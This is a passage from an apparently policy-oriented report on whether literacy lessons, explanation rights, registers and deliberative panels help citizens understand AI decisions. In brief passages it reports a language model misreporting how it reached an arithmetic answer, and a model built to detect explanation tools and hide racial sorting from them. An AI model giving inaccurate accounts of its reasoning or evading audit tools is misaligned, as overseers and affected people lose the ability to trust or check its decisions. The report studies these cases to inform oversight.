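In the United States, climate change seemed a good test of the deficit model, because many people were less worried about it than scientists were. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*, asked 1,540 American adults to rate the risk from 0 to 10. They also gave them a standard science quiz and 14 word problems, including a well-known trap: a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, so how much is the ball? (The answer is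 5 cents, although 10 comes to mind first.)

People with high scores were very slightly less worried than people with low scores, though they should have been more worried if ignorance were the reason for low concern. Values mattered far more. On average, "egalitarian communitarians", who favour equality and collective responsibility, rated the risk at 7.4, while "hierarchical individualists", who accept social ranks and dislike government interference, rated it at 3.15.

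The gap between the groups was also wider among people with more knowledge. Among egalitarian communitarians, concern rose a little with literacy and numeracy (a correlation of 0.08), while among hierarchical individualists it fell a little (−0.12). The same thing happened with nuclear power. These correlations are small, and the groups differed by more than four points overall, so knowledge widened an existing division.

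Kahan and colleagues explain this much as Downs explains the behavior of the rational voter. A worker at an Oklahoma oil refinery can't change the climate by worrying about it, but he might lose friends at work if he does. He therefore benefits from sharing his colleagues' view, and if he is good with numbers, he will be better at finding evidence for it. The survey could not test this explanation because it compared people at only one point in time.

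A later experiment by Kahan and three colleagues, *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (2017), came closer to doing so. Participants read a table of results that suggested the wrong conclusion at a glance, and they had to compare proportions to reach the right one. When the table was about a skin cream, people who were good with numbers did better. When the same figures were about gun control, these people did much better if the right answer suited their politics than if it didn't. This finding matters for voters who have to interpret a welfare agency's error rates. However, Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large, representative American sample.

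Other studies are just as mixed. *The polarizing impact of numeracy, economic literacy, and science literacy* (Savadori, Dickson and colleagues, 2022) found that people in the Italian city of Trento with more numerical, economic and scientific knowledge were further apart on immigration. The paper also describes COVID-19 research in which numeracy seemed to polarise people until the researchers took verbal ability into account. Another group of researchers found no such polarisation over genetically modified food or nanotechnology in the United States, perhaps because neither had become part of the main political conflicts there.

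A personal stake may also make a difference. *Forest Owners' Response to Climate Change* (Blennow, Persson and colleagues, 2016) reports a survey of 766 private forest owners in Sweden and Germany. Those with a university education were, if anything, more likely to believe that climate change would affect their forest, whether they valued it mainly for profit, mushrooms or wildlife. This doesn't refute Kahan's result, because a degree is a crude measure of science literacy and what people want from a forest is not the same as their politics. But a forest owner who is wrong about the climate may plant the wrong trees, whereas the refinery worker loses nothing by being wrong. A claimant checking her own benefit letter has a personal stake like the forest owner's, while a voter judging the government's use of AI is more like the refinery worker.

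### Information that did change beliefs

People accept some facts even on divisive subjects. In *Simple Messages Help Set the Record Straight about Scientific Agreement*, Myers, Maibach and colleagues (2015) showed 1,116 Americans a mock news page. Most saw an advertisement on it saying how many climate scientists have concluded that humans are changing the climate, and the rest saw one for a mobile phone. All of them then estimated how many climate scientists agree.

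People who had seen the phone guessed 63%, when the true figure is about 97%. Those who had seen one of the messages guessed about 9 points higher on average, and the effect did not differ significantly between liberals and conservatives. People who read "97.5% of climate scientists" guessed 78% on average, but those who read "an overwhelming majority" guessed 62%, no better than those who had seen the phone. In a second experiment, people gave higher estimates if they had guessed before seeing the true figure.

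This is less impressive than it sounds, because participants mainly had to repeat a number they had just read. They learned what experts believe, which is an information shortcut rather than one of the three kinds of understanding. Still, a voter without time to study a benefit system might reasonably want to know whether most independent auditors think it works.

Learning how something works can also change people's beliefs. Michael Ranney and Dav Clark (2016) found that a short explanation of how greenhouse gases trap heat made Americans, including conservatives, more likely to accept that the planet is warming. So explaining things to people can still be useful, despite Kahan's results. A person may know many scientific facts and still not have come across the one that bears on the question.

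### Teaching people about AI

AI literacy means knowledge and skills for using, judging and questioning AI systems. Lessons in it resemble the science campaigns of the 1980s, but they may not make people more enthusiastic about AI. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025), the marketing researchers Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel found that people who know less about AI are usually more willing to use it. AI seems more magical to them, especially when it does something they thought only humans could do. The deficit model would predict the opposite. The finding also suggests that companies selling AI have little commercial reason to explain it.

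In 2025 the OECD and the European Commission published a joint draft framework for schools that lists abilities pupils should have, such as deciding whether to accept, revise or reject what an AI system produces. This is a good goal, but a framework can't show whether teaching achieves it. The OECD plans to test media and AI literacy among 15-year-olds in 2029 as part of PISA, its international comparison of pupils. The results should show how much pupils know, but not which lessons they learned it from.

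Experiments with adults are more informative. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) asked people to play a large language model in training. These participants first predicted the next word in a text, then imitated example answers, and finally chose between two acceptable answers to earn a reward. A control group watched a video about the history of AI. Each of the 274 participants, all US residents, then talked to one of three chatbots. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, another tried to get money from them without giving a reason, and the third helped them book a hotel while steering them towards "featured" ones.

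The role-play reduced the odds that a chatbot would persuade someone by 42%, though the true reduction could be anywhere from 1% to 66%. At 42%, if the chatbot had persuaded half of the control group, for example, it would have persuaded about 37% of the role-play group. Participants also rated their own AI literacy higher, at 55 out of 70 compared with 51, but the researchers didn't test their knowledge. The lesson was mainly about how language models work, which is mechanism knowledge. It also included examples of manipulation, so the warning may have helped more than the explanation did.

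All three chatbots persuaded fewer people, including the one collecting for charity, so people may have become more suspicious in general rather than better at spotting a swindle. There are some signs of better judgement. People who had done the role-play gave more to the charity on average than the control group did ($72 against $63) and less to the swindler ($43 against $61), but these averages leave out everyone who refused to pay. The role-play group also considered the hotel chatbot more truthful than the control group did, even though it was promoting certain hotels.

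Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, tested something closer to finding mistakes. They made three videos, each under five minutes long, that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. The machine video explained how a model produces text. In the first experiment, with 470 Americans, those who watched the companion video were more likely to think that language models have mental capacities such as intentions. The other two videos didn't change such beliefs, perhaps because most people already thought of chatbots as machines.

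In a second experiment, 604 people looked up facts using answers from a language model, some of which contradicted themselves. Those who had watched the machine video were less likely to rely on the contradictory answers, so knowing a little about how the models work can apparently help people notice that something is wrong. But contradictions are the easiest errors to catch, because the reader only has to compare sentences. In earlier research that Chen and colleagues describe, people were much less sensitive to whether an answer was correct. If a chatbot gives the wrong appeal deadline clearly and consistently, a claimant who knows how language models work may still believe it.

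### Better judges, or only warier ones?

Suppose a welfare agency sends out 100 decisions, 10 of them wrong, and claimants challenge 10 at random. On average, one of the decisions they challenge will be wrong. A course that makes claimants more suspicious might lead them to challenge 30 at random, of which, on average, three would be wrong. A better course would help them choose which decisions to challenge, so that they still challenge 10 but eight of those are wrong. A survey of trust in the agency might show a large change after the first course and none after the second, although only the second made claimants better judges.

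Most of this research would miss that difference. Allum and Sturgis measured approval of science, Kahan measured concern, and Myers measured whether people believed a figure. Fan came closer by including both a charity and a swindler, but only Chen's second experiment compared how people treated sound and faulty answers. A weak link between knowledge and approval doesn't show that knowledge is useless for oversight, because someone who learns how often a system makes mistakes might approve of it less and judge it better.

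None of these studies tested whether people could find out who was responsible for a mistake and get that person to act. The Cumbrian farmers knew that the bentonite experiment would fail, but it went ahead anyway. They had more success in getting compensation for lower sheep prices. Buyers paid much less for sheep that inspectors had marked with paint as contaminated, and the farmers' union pressed the government until it covered the losses.

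## Do explanations and transparency rules help people understand AI decisions?

People get an explanation just after a bank or an agency has turned them down, when they have the best reason to read it carefully, whereas lessons about AI usually come before any system has affected them. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have tried to give people a right to such explanations.

### The right to an explanation in Europe

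The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has covered automated decisions since 2018. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary, Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the person consents. Anyone who faces such a decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved", but for years it was unclear what a company had to hand over.

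In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on what companies must tell customers about automated credit checks. An Austrian phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated check by the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria, although her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). Under the ruling, summarised in the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because that would be neither concise nor intelligible. The court suggested telling her how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides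 how much of it the customer may see.

This right applies only if a machine made the decision. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it, so a bank can't avoid the rule just by having a clerk sign the refusal. But if caseworkers at a welfare agency really checked every cut a system proposed, the mother in the benefit example might have no right under the GDPR to learn what the software contributed.

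The rules may change. The European Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22, and the campaign group EDRi (2026) criticises the proposal for giving up the principle that such decisions are forbidden unless an exception applies. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that an early compromise text by the member states dropped this change. The member states agreed their common position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but the European Parliament will probably not settle its own until February 2027 (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026), so the 2018 rules still apply. Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but passed a law in 2025 that loosens its version of Article 22.

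The EU's AI Act, a separate law from 2024, also covers decisions that a person makes based on an AI system's output. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, an organisation that uses certain "high-risk" systems must give people "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to decide who gets benefits and, as Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes, those that assess people's creditworthiness.

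It is unclear when people can start using this right. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026 as the start date. The amendment that the EU passed that July, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the rules on which systems count as high-risk, but not Article 86. Those rules now apply to credit and benefit systems from 2 December 2027, and because the right covers only high-risk systems, it may be of little use until then. Systems already in use by that date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A welfare agency could therefore have almost four years before it owes the mother an explanation under this law.

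Article 4 of the AI Act covers the AI literacy only of people who operate AI systems for an organisation. It originally required organisations to ensure, as far as they could, that these people had "a sufficient level" of AI literacy. Since July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, organisations have only had to take measures to "support the development of AI literacy" and don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Better-trained caseworkers might explain decisions better, but Article 4 doesn't require anyone to tell claimants anything.

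### Colorado's shorter law

In 2024, Colorado passed the first comprehensive AI law in any American state, but replaced it before it took effect. The original would have required organisations to take steps against algorithmic discrimination, where a system unlawfully treats groups of people differently. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that, after delays and a lawsuit, a federal court blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026. The governor signed a narrower law on 14 May. It will apply from 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

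The new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about consumers, even if a person makes the final choice. Companies must disclose that they use such a tool and, according to Particle News, explain an unfavourable decision in plain language within 30 days. People can correct wrong information and, in some cases, have a person reconsider the decision. But the privacy group EPIC points out that many industries are exempt and that only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, so a rejected applicant can't sue.

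| Rule | What someone must tell the affected person | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Which of their data went into an automated decision, and how | In force, with changes under negotiation |
| AI Act, Article 86 | What role a high-risk system played, and the main elements of the decision | Doubtful before December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 4 | Nothing, since it concerns staff | In force, but weakened in July 2026 |
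| Colorado's 2026 law | That an automated tool was used, and why the decision went against them | Due to start on 1 January 2027 |

These rules mostly help one person understand how one decision was made, and give them some knowledge of how to challenge it. They give voters hardly any knowledge of the effects of AI decisions. A woman who receives a clear explanation for a refused loan still can't tell whether the bank refuses women more often than men with similar finances. Colorado has moved further toward informing individuals. Its new law drops the duty to prevent discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), and the National Law Review describes a shift from assessing risks to giving consumers notice and recourse.

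### Three explanations of one refused loan

Suppose the couple from the benefit example apply for a loan of 12,000. They earn 3,000 a month and missed one payment on an earlier loan when the father's wages were late. The bank calculates

score = 50 + 10 × income − 2 × loan − 15 × missed payments,

with monthly income and the loan in thousands, and approves anyone who scores at least 50. The couple score 50 + 30 − 24 − 15 = 41, so the bank refuses.

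One kind of explanation lists the factors that weighed most, which requires comparing the couple with other applicants. If the average applicant earns 3,200, asks for 10,000 and has missed 0.2 payments, the average score is 59. Compared with that average, the couple lose 2 points on income, 4 on the size of the loan and 12 on the missed payment, so the missed payment mattered most. But the bank could equally compare them with the applicants it approved. If those applicants on average also earn 3,200 but borrow only 4,000 and have missed 0.1 payments, the couple lose 16 points on the size of the loan and 13.5 on the missed payment. Both lists are accurate, but in the second the main reason is the size of the loan.

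The bank could instead describe a change that would have altered the result, which researchers call a counterfactual explanation. The couple would have got the loan if they had asked for 7,500, earned 3,900, or not missed the payment. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed such explanations in 2017 to help people challenge decisions without revealing how the model works. The CJEU suggested something similar in the Austrian case.

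A counterfactual is easy to act on, but the bank chooses which one to give. If the bank had recorded the missed payment by mistake, advice to borrow less would still be true, but it would hide the error. The list of factors would be more useful here, because the couple would see the missed payment on it and could object. In the benefit case, however, a one-sentence counterfactual would be enough for the mother to learn exactly what to prove: "If we had spread the back pay over three months, your payment would have stayed at 900."

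The bank could also describe the system in general, including the formula, the data that went into it and how often approved borrowers failed to repay. This helps a regulator or a journalist more than the couple, who would have to use it to work out how the system decided their own case. They might manage with three inputs, but a real lender may use hundreds that affect one another.

### When the explanation doesn't match the model

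A bank that assesses applicants with a simple formula can easily explain its decisions, because anyone can see what it calculated. With a complex model, the bank may need a separate program to produce the explanation. A widely used program called LIME makes many small changes to an applicant's details, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. This formula roughly describes how the model behaves for similar applicants, but the model didn't use it to produce its output. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that such explanations must sometimes be wrong, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace the model. She thinks that for important decisions, organisations should use models simple enough to read directly.

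An organisation could also deliberately produce misleading explanations. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack and colleagues built a model that sorted criminal defendants by race alone. Explanation programs test a model on altered records, which often don't resemble real people, so Slack's team made the model detect these records and apply a harmless rule to them. The explanations then often gave an irrelevant factor as the most important, while the model still sorted real defendants by race.

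Chatbots can explain their own reasoning, but their explanations may be inaccurate. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it described adding the ones and carrying the one, the method taught in school. If a welfare agency used a language model to assess claims and write the decision letters, the reasons in a letter might likewise sound plausible but not reflect how the model reached the decision.

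Officials also sometimes give reasons that were not their real ones. Appeals still work when the stated reason is false, because the claimant can disprove it. If the reason is true but did not decide the case, she will argue about the wrong thing. A counterfactual, which states what change in the data would have changed the result, is easier to check than a list of factors, because an auditor can enter that change and see whether the result is different.

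### What people learn from explanations

People may not understand even an accurate explanation. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues tested this in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (2019), with 199 people and an algorithm that decided university admissions. Some participants could change an applicant's details and see how the decision changed, while others saw a fixed display. Some versions also showed how the algorithm worked internally. The researchers asked participants factual questions about the algorithm, and also asked how well they thought they understood it.

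Interactive displays and displays of the algorithm's inner workings both improved people's answers. Interaction helped more but took more time. This is good evidence that ordinary people can learn how an algorithm works from a well-designed explanation. People did not trust the algorithm more when they understood it better.

Counterfactual explanations have a less certain advantage. Lenart Celar and Ruth Byrne (2023) ran four experiments with 731 people, who read about an AI system's decisions, such as whether someone was over the alcohol limit for driving. Some explanations were counterfactual ("if you had done this, the result would have been different") and others were causal ("because you did this"). People considered the counterfactual explanations more helpful, but were no better at predicting the system's next decision after reading them. They did make better decisions of their own,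 which may be more useful to a claimant than predicting what happens to other people.

Understanding a model doesn't necessarily help people catch its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked 3,800 people across several experiments to estimate the prices of New York flats with a model's help. The model used either two or eight facts about each flat, and only some people could see how it weighted them. People who saw the weights of the two-fact model were the best at working out what it would predict, but they did not follow its advice more closely when it was good.

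The researchers also included unusual flats, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms, that the model priced far too high. People who could see the model's weights were worse at noticing and correcting these errors than people who saw only the price. The researchers suspect that information overload was the cause, and that people who were busy studying the arithmetic paid less attention to the odd flat. A benefit letter that shows every step of the calculation could similarly distract a claimant from noticing that the income on the first line is wrong.

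Recent experiments with language models had similar results. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with a model's help. People relied more on the model's answers when it explained them, whether the answers were right or wrong. They were less likely to accept wrong answers when the model linked to sources or its explanation contradicted itself. Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the answers were no more accurate. Neither experiment directly tested any of the three kinds of understanding, but both measured whether people can tell good answers from bad ones.

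Research on public bodies has mostly measured trust rather than understanding. In *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2023), the Dutch researcher Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen presented participants with a refused visa and a suspicion of welfare fraud. He varied whether outsiders could inspect the algorithm and whether the authority explained its result. An explanation increased trust more than access to the algorithm did, although the effects differed between the two decisions. This finding can help an authority that wants people to accept its decisions, but participants might have trusted a misleading explanation just as much. In a small study, Malin Eiband and colleagues (2019) found that explanations with no real content produced about as much trust as genuine ones.

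### The illusion of explanatory depth

People are also poor judges of whether they have understood an explanation. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) asked Yale students to rate how well they understood devices such as zips, flush toilets and locks. The students then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices worked and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell, because the attempt revealed gaps they had not noticed. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth.

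The illusion was weaker for facts such as capital cities, procedures such as baking biscuits, and the plots of films. People know at once whether they can name a capital, but they rarely have to explain how a lock works, and seeing its parts may feel like knowing how they work together. If so, people may overestimate their mechanism knowledge more than their accountability knowledge. For example, a claimant who doesn't know the appeal deadline soon realizes this when someone asks her for the date.

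Michael Chromik and colleagues looked for the same illusion in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021). They gave people without technical training explanations that listed how much each factor had raised or lowered a model's individual predictions. Forty people took part in supervised sessions and 107 online. Participants rated how well they understood the model, answered questions that tested their understanding, and then rated it lower. They had seen why the model made several particular predictions and mistook this for knowledge of how it worked in general. A claimant who has read the letter about her own case could make the same mistake and assume she knows how the agency treats everyone.

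Philip Fernbach and colleagues (2013) found that after Americans tried to explain how policies such as carbon trading work, they felt less sure they understood them and took more moderate positions. Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio (2021) repeated the research three times and found the same loss of confidence, but no moderation. Asking voters to explain an AI policy may therefore show them how little they know about it without changing their position on it.

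### Public registers of algorithms

Unlike a letter explaining one decision to one household, a register is open to everyone, including voters who have never claimed a benefit. Britain has published records of government algorithms under a common standard since 2021, and in 2024 it made this compulsory for central government departments. The template covers what a tool does, which team is responsible for it, what data it uses and how people can appeal, so someone who finds the right entry could learn a good deal about the system.

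Many government AI systems are missing from public registers. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported in *Use of AI in Government* (2025) that the British register held only 33 records in January 2025, almost a year after it became compulsory. The register has grown since, but its length doesn't show how many tools are still missing. The Netherlands opened a national register in December 2022. For *Focus on AI in Central Government* (2024), the Dutch Court of Audit asked 70 central government organisations what AI they used and identified 433 systems, only 5% of which were in the register. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the 433 systems, so even with a complete register, readers would have learned little about the systems' effects.

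The EU is building a database of high-risk AI systems, but it will contain less than lawmakers first planned. A company may decide that its system is not high-risk even though it is used in a high-risk area such as welfare. The company still has to register the system, but the public entry no longer has to include its reasons or the countries where it sells the system, according to EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026). An outsider would need those reasons to argue that the company was wrong. EDRi campaigned against the whole amendment, but its account of these two changes matches the amended law.

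There is little public evidence on who reads registers. In 2021 the consultancy BritainThinks asked a small group of people what the British one should contain. They wanted a short summary for the public and more detail for experts and journalists, whom they expected to do most of the checking. This division of labour is reasonable, but it means a register helps voters only if someone else reads it and reports what they find.

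It is hard to find a serious fault that came to light because someone read a register. One of the clearest recent British cases emerged through a freedom of information request by the campaign group Public Law Project. The group obtained the Department for Work and Pensions' analysis of whether the model that screens claims for advance payments treated groups fairly. The department had found differences by age, disability and nationality, among other things, as the *Guardian* reported in December 2024. It already knew about these effects but had not published its findings. Registers could make such requests easier, because a campaigner has to know that a model exists before she can ask for its test results.

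### What the Bank of England learned about plain writing

Central banks have had a similar problem for much longer, because few people read what they publish about interest rates and fewer understand it. In November 2017, the Bank of England began issuing a simpler summary of its quarterly *Inflation Report*, with short sentences, icons and charts. David Bholat and colleagues tested the summary in *Enhancing Central Bank Communications Using Simple and Relatable Information* (2019) by having members of the British public each read one version of the Bank's message and then answer questions about it.

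People who read the new summary answered more questions correctly than those who read the traditional one. Bholat and colleagues then rewrote the new summary to begin with what prices and interest rates meant for readers' lives, and comprehension rose again. The questions tested whether readers had understood the Bank's message about the economy, which is closest to effects knowledge. They did not test whether people could explain the Bank's forecasting model or say who appoints its governor.

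A welfare agency could run the same kind of trial on its letters at little cost. It would send each claimant one of two versions at random, then ask each group what had changed and how to appeal. The agency would have to measure its error rate before it could inform voters in the same way.

The participants were also given a text to read, but most voters will never open a central bank's report. A short message may work almost as well as a long one. Olivier Coibion, Yuriy Gorodnichenko and Michael Weber (2022) gave nearly 20,000 Americans different information about inflation. Telling people the Federal Reserve's inflation target changed their expectations about as much as having them read the full statement from its latest policy meeting, while a newspaper article about the meeting had only half the effect. Most of the change disappeared within six months, much less than the usual time between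 elections.

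## What do citizens learn in mini-publics, and does it spread?

A mini-public is a group of citizens chosen by lot who are given information and time to deliberate on a public question. Jacquet and van der Does (2020), in *The Consequences of Deliberative Minipublics*, call such groups the most celebrated attempt to put deliberative democracy into practice. A member has a good reason to learn, unlike someone reading a public register, because one of 24 people advising a whole state can expect her opinion to count in a way that one voter among millions cannot. But when only a few dozen or a few hundred people take part, voters in general will be better informed only if what the members learn reaches them.

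### How a Deliberative Poll and a citizens' assembly work

A Deliberative Poll is a mini-public whose members answer a survey before and after they deliberate, often alongside a control group that doesn't deliberate. The political scientist James Fishkin holds the trademark on the name and has co-written much of the research, so he has an interest in the results.

One of the largest face-to-face polls, America in One Room, brought 523 registered voters to a hotel in Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. According to *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024), the research organisation NORC recruited participants from a panel it had drawn at random from the whole country. They answered a questionnaire before seeing any material, then received briefing papers with arguments for and against each proposal. A committee of people with different political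 views had checked the papers for balance and accuracy.

At the hotel, the organisers randomly assigned participants to groups of about 13, each with a moderator. Each group discussed one subject, such as immigration or health care, for 90 minutes and agreed on questions. It then joined the other groups for another 90 minutes to put the questions to experts who disagreed with each other. After covering five subjects, everyone answered the original questionnaire again, rating 47 proposals from 0 to 10. Nobody had to reach agreement or tell the group how they had answered.

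Another 844 voters answered the same questions but did not attend. This control group is needed because people may change their minds after a news story, or just because they were asked the same question twice. If average support for a proposal rose from 5.0 to 6.2 among participants and from 5.0 to 5.3 in the control group, the event would account for 0.9 of the 1.2 points.

A citizens' assembly also chooses its members by lot, briefs them, and has them meet in small groups and question experts, but it usually runs over several weekends and ends with a vote on recommendations. The Irish assembly that considered abortion in 2016 and 2017 had 99 citizens and a judge as chair. Assemblies often have no control group, which makes it harder to tell what their members would have learned anyway.

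The size of a panel affects how well it can represent the public. If half of all voters support a proposal, a random sample of 523 will usually contain between 46% and 54% who do, but a random panel of 24 could easily contain anything from 30% to 70%. A small panel can also miss minorities. If 5% of families have irregular wages, a random panel of 24 will include none of them about 29% of the time (0.95²⁴ ≈ 0.29). Organisers of small panels therefore choose members to match the population on characteristics such as age and sex, but they can't do this for every characteristic that might matter.

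### What participants learn, and from what

*Using a Deliberative Poll on breast cancer screening* reports that 1% of participants in a Danish poll had a high level of knowledge about screening when they joined, and 56% did after watching an information video. This was mainly effects knowledge, because the poll was about the benefits and harms of screening. The gain came before participants had discussed anything with each other, so perhaps the video would have produced it without a meeting.

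A much larger experiment in Tanzania tested this directly. The country had found natural gas worth roughly fifteen times its annual GDP and had to decide what to do with the money. Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues (2020), in *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse*, interviewed 2,001 adults in 200 villages and urban neighbourhoods. They invited a random 702 of them to watch a 30-minute video about the choices, and all of them did. They then invited 401 of these viewers to a two-day Deliberative Poll in Dar es Salaam. Some weeks later, interviewers phoned everyone and asked about the gas again.

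People who only watched the video scored 0.13 standard deviations higher on a quiz than the control group, and people who were also invited to deliberate scored 0.33 higher. If quiz scores followed a bell curve, the first gain would move an average person to about the 55th percentile and the second to about the 63rd. Sandefur and colleagues describe the two gains as statistically indistinguishable, but the margins of error in their results suggest that the difference is probably real. The quiz covered when and where the gas was found and roughly how much money it would bring. The question about the amount of money comes closest to testing effects knowledge, but no question covered who would be responsible for the money.

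The video alone taught people some facts but had no detectable effect on what they wanted the government to do. The video and deliberation together also taught people facts, and made them more willing to sell the gas abroad and less willing to hand out the proceeds as cash, by nearly 0.3 standard deviations in each case.

*Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, 2010) reports a similar result for opinions from an earlier experiment in New Haven, Connecticut. The researchers brought together 133 residents to discuss the future of a local airport and whether towns should share the property taxes from new businesses. All participants received briefing papers on both subjects, but half of the groups discussed the airport first and the other half discussed taxes first. The researchers surveyed everyone at the halfway point, so people who had not yet discussed a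 subject served as the control group for those who had.

J-PAL's *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States* reports that participants who had already discussed tax sharing had changed their views on it dramatically, while those who had not yet discussed it had not changed theirs at all. Reading the papers and chatting over coffee therefore made little difference by themselves. The session on the airport had a smaller effect, probably because people had already heard most of the arguments. In the previous year, the main local newspaper had published 74 articles about the airport and only seven that mentioned tax sharing. Few voters have heard a full debate about how a welfare agency calculates income, so deliberating about it might change opinions more than deliberating about a familiar subject.

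The New Haven researchers measured opinions rather than any of the three kinds of understanding. Neither experiment can isolate the effect of talking to other citizens, because participants also questioned experts. In Tanzania they also spent two days on the subject, compared with half an hour for those who only saw the video. A fairer test would give a third group two days of expert lectures with no discussion.

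People may also learn more because they know a discussion is coming. Kevin Esterling, Michael Neblo and David Lazer (2011) arranged for members of the US Congress to discuss immigration online with small groups of randomly chosen constituents. The constituents became better informed mainly because they paid more attention to the subject outside the sessions. If this is typical, a mini-public works partly by giving people a reason to read the news. Members of Poland's first national citizens' assembly, on energy poverty, felt they knew more afterwards, but this is weaker evidence of learning because people often overestimate how well they understand something.

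### Does it last until the next election?

Fishkin and colleagues surveyed the Dallas participants and the control group again ten months and about a year after the event, and once more after the presidential election of November 2020. Immediately after the weekend, the average Republican and the average Democrat had moved closer together on 20 of the 26 most divisive proposals. Ten months later, opinions had largely moved back, and the event no longer had a clear effect on them compared with the control group.

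Their political knowledge followed the opposite pattern. The researchers asked which party controlled the Senate and which controlled the House, topics the weekend had not covered. Participants did no better immediately after deliberating, but they did better ten months later. They were also following the campaign more closely than the control group and were more likely to think their opinions were worth listening to. Fishkin and colleagues conclude that the weekend had started a "civic awakening", after which people kept learning on their own.

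Knowing which party controls the Senate helps voters hold politicians accountable in a small way, because they need it to decide whom to blame for a law. But two questions are a limited test. The study also provides less evidence on whether people remembered what they had learned about health care or immigration. That evidence would better indicate whether voters would remember an audit of a benefit system.

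The weekend may also have affected votes. Shortly before the election, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28 percentage points among participants and by about 4 points in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues tried to explain this difference with a method called mediation analysis, which uses two equations:

M = i₁ + aT + error

Y = i₂ + c′T + bM + error

T is whether someone took part, M is a possible intermediate step, such as how closely she followed the campaign, and Y is whether she voted. The effect of T on Y that passes through M is a × b. For example, if taking part made people 10 percentage points more likely to follow the campaign closely (a), and following it closely made them 20 points more likely to vote (b), the weekend would raise turnout by 2 points through M.

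The analysis suggests that changes of opinion during the weekend made participants about 2 percentage points more likely to vote for Biden, and moderate participants about 6 points more likely. These effects are much too small to explain the whole difference between the groups. The method assumes that nothing else influences both M and Y, which is hard to guarantee. For example, someone who became more worried about politics in 2020 for private reasons might have both followed the news and voted. The two groups were similar in age, education and party, but people willing to spend a weekend in Dallas may have differed in ways the survey did not record.

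Some of this fading is harmless. Fishkin and colleagues point out that the members of a mini-public that advises a government need to be well informed only when they give their advice. The fading is a greater problem if the aim is an electorate that can judge a minister four years later.

### What Oregon's voters learned from a page

Oregon has tried to share what a small panel learns with other voters before an election. Its Citizens' Initiative Review brings together 20 to 24 registered voters, chosen to match the state's population, to study one ballot measure. For four or five days they question independent experts and campaigners from both sides. They then write a one-page summary of the most important facts and the strongest accurate arguments for and against the measure. The state prints this page in the official pamphlet it mails to every registered voter.

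*Deliberative panels as a source of public knowledge* (Gastil, Ársælsson and colleagues, 2023) combined experiments on 13 such reviews, held between 2010 and 2018 in Oregon and four other states. In these experiments, 10,872 voters judged whether claims about a proposal were true or false, and a randomly chosen group read the panel's page before judging.

| Comparison | Correct answers without the panel's page | Correct answers with it |
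|---|---|---|
| All 13 reviews | 44% | 54% to 60% |
| Panel's page in place of the official guide | 44% | 50% |
| Panel's page in addition to the official guide | 49% | 60% |

The top row has a range because Gastil and colleagues give the result both as about 60% correct and as a gain of about ten percentage points. Only the first review, on prison sentences, produced no improvement. Democrats and Republicans learned about equally, which is encouraging given Kahan's finding that knowledge can push political groups further apart. The claims were about the policy on the ballot, so the test came closest to measuring effects knowledge. Voters answered soon after reading the page, while it was fresh in their minds.

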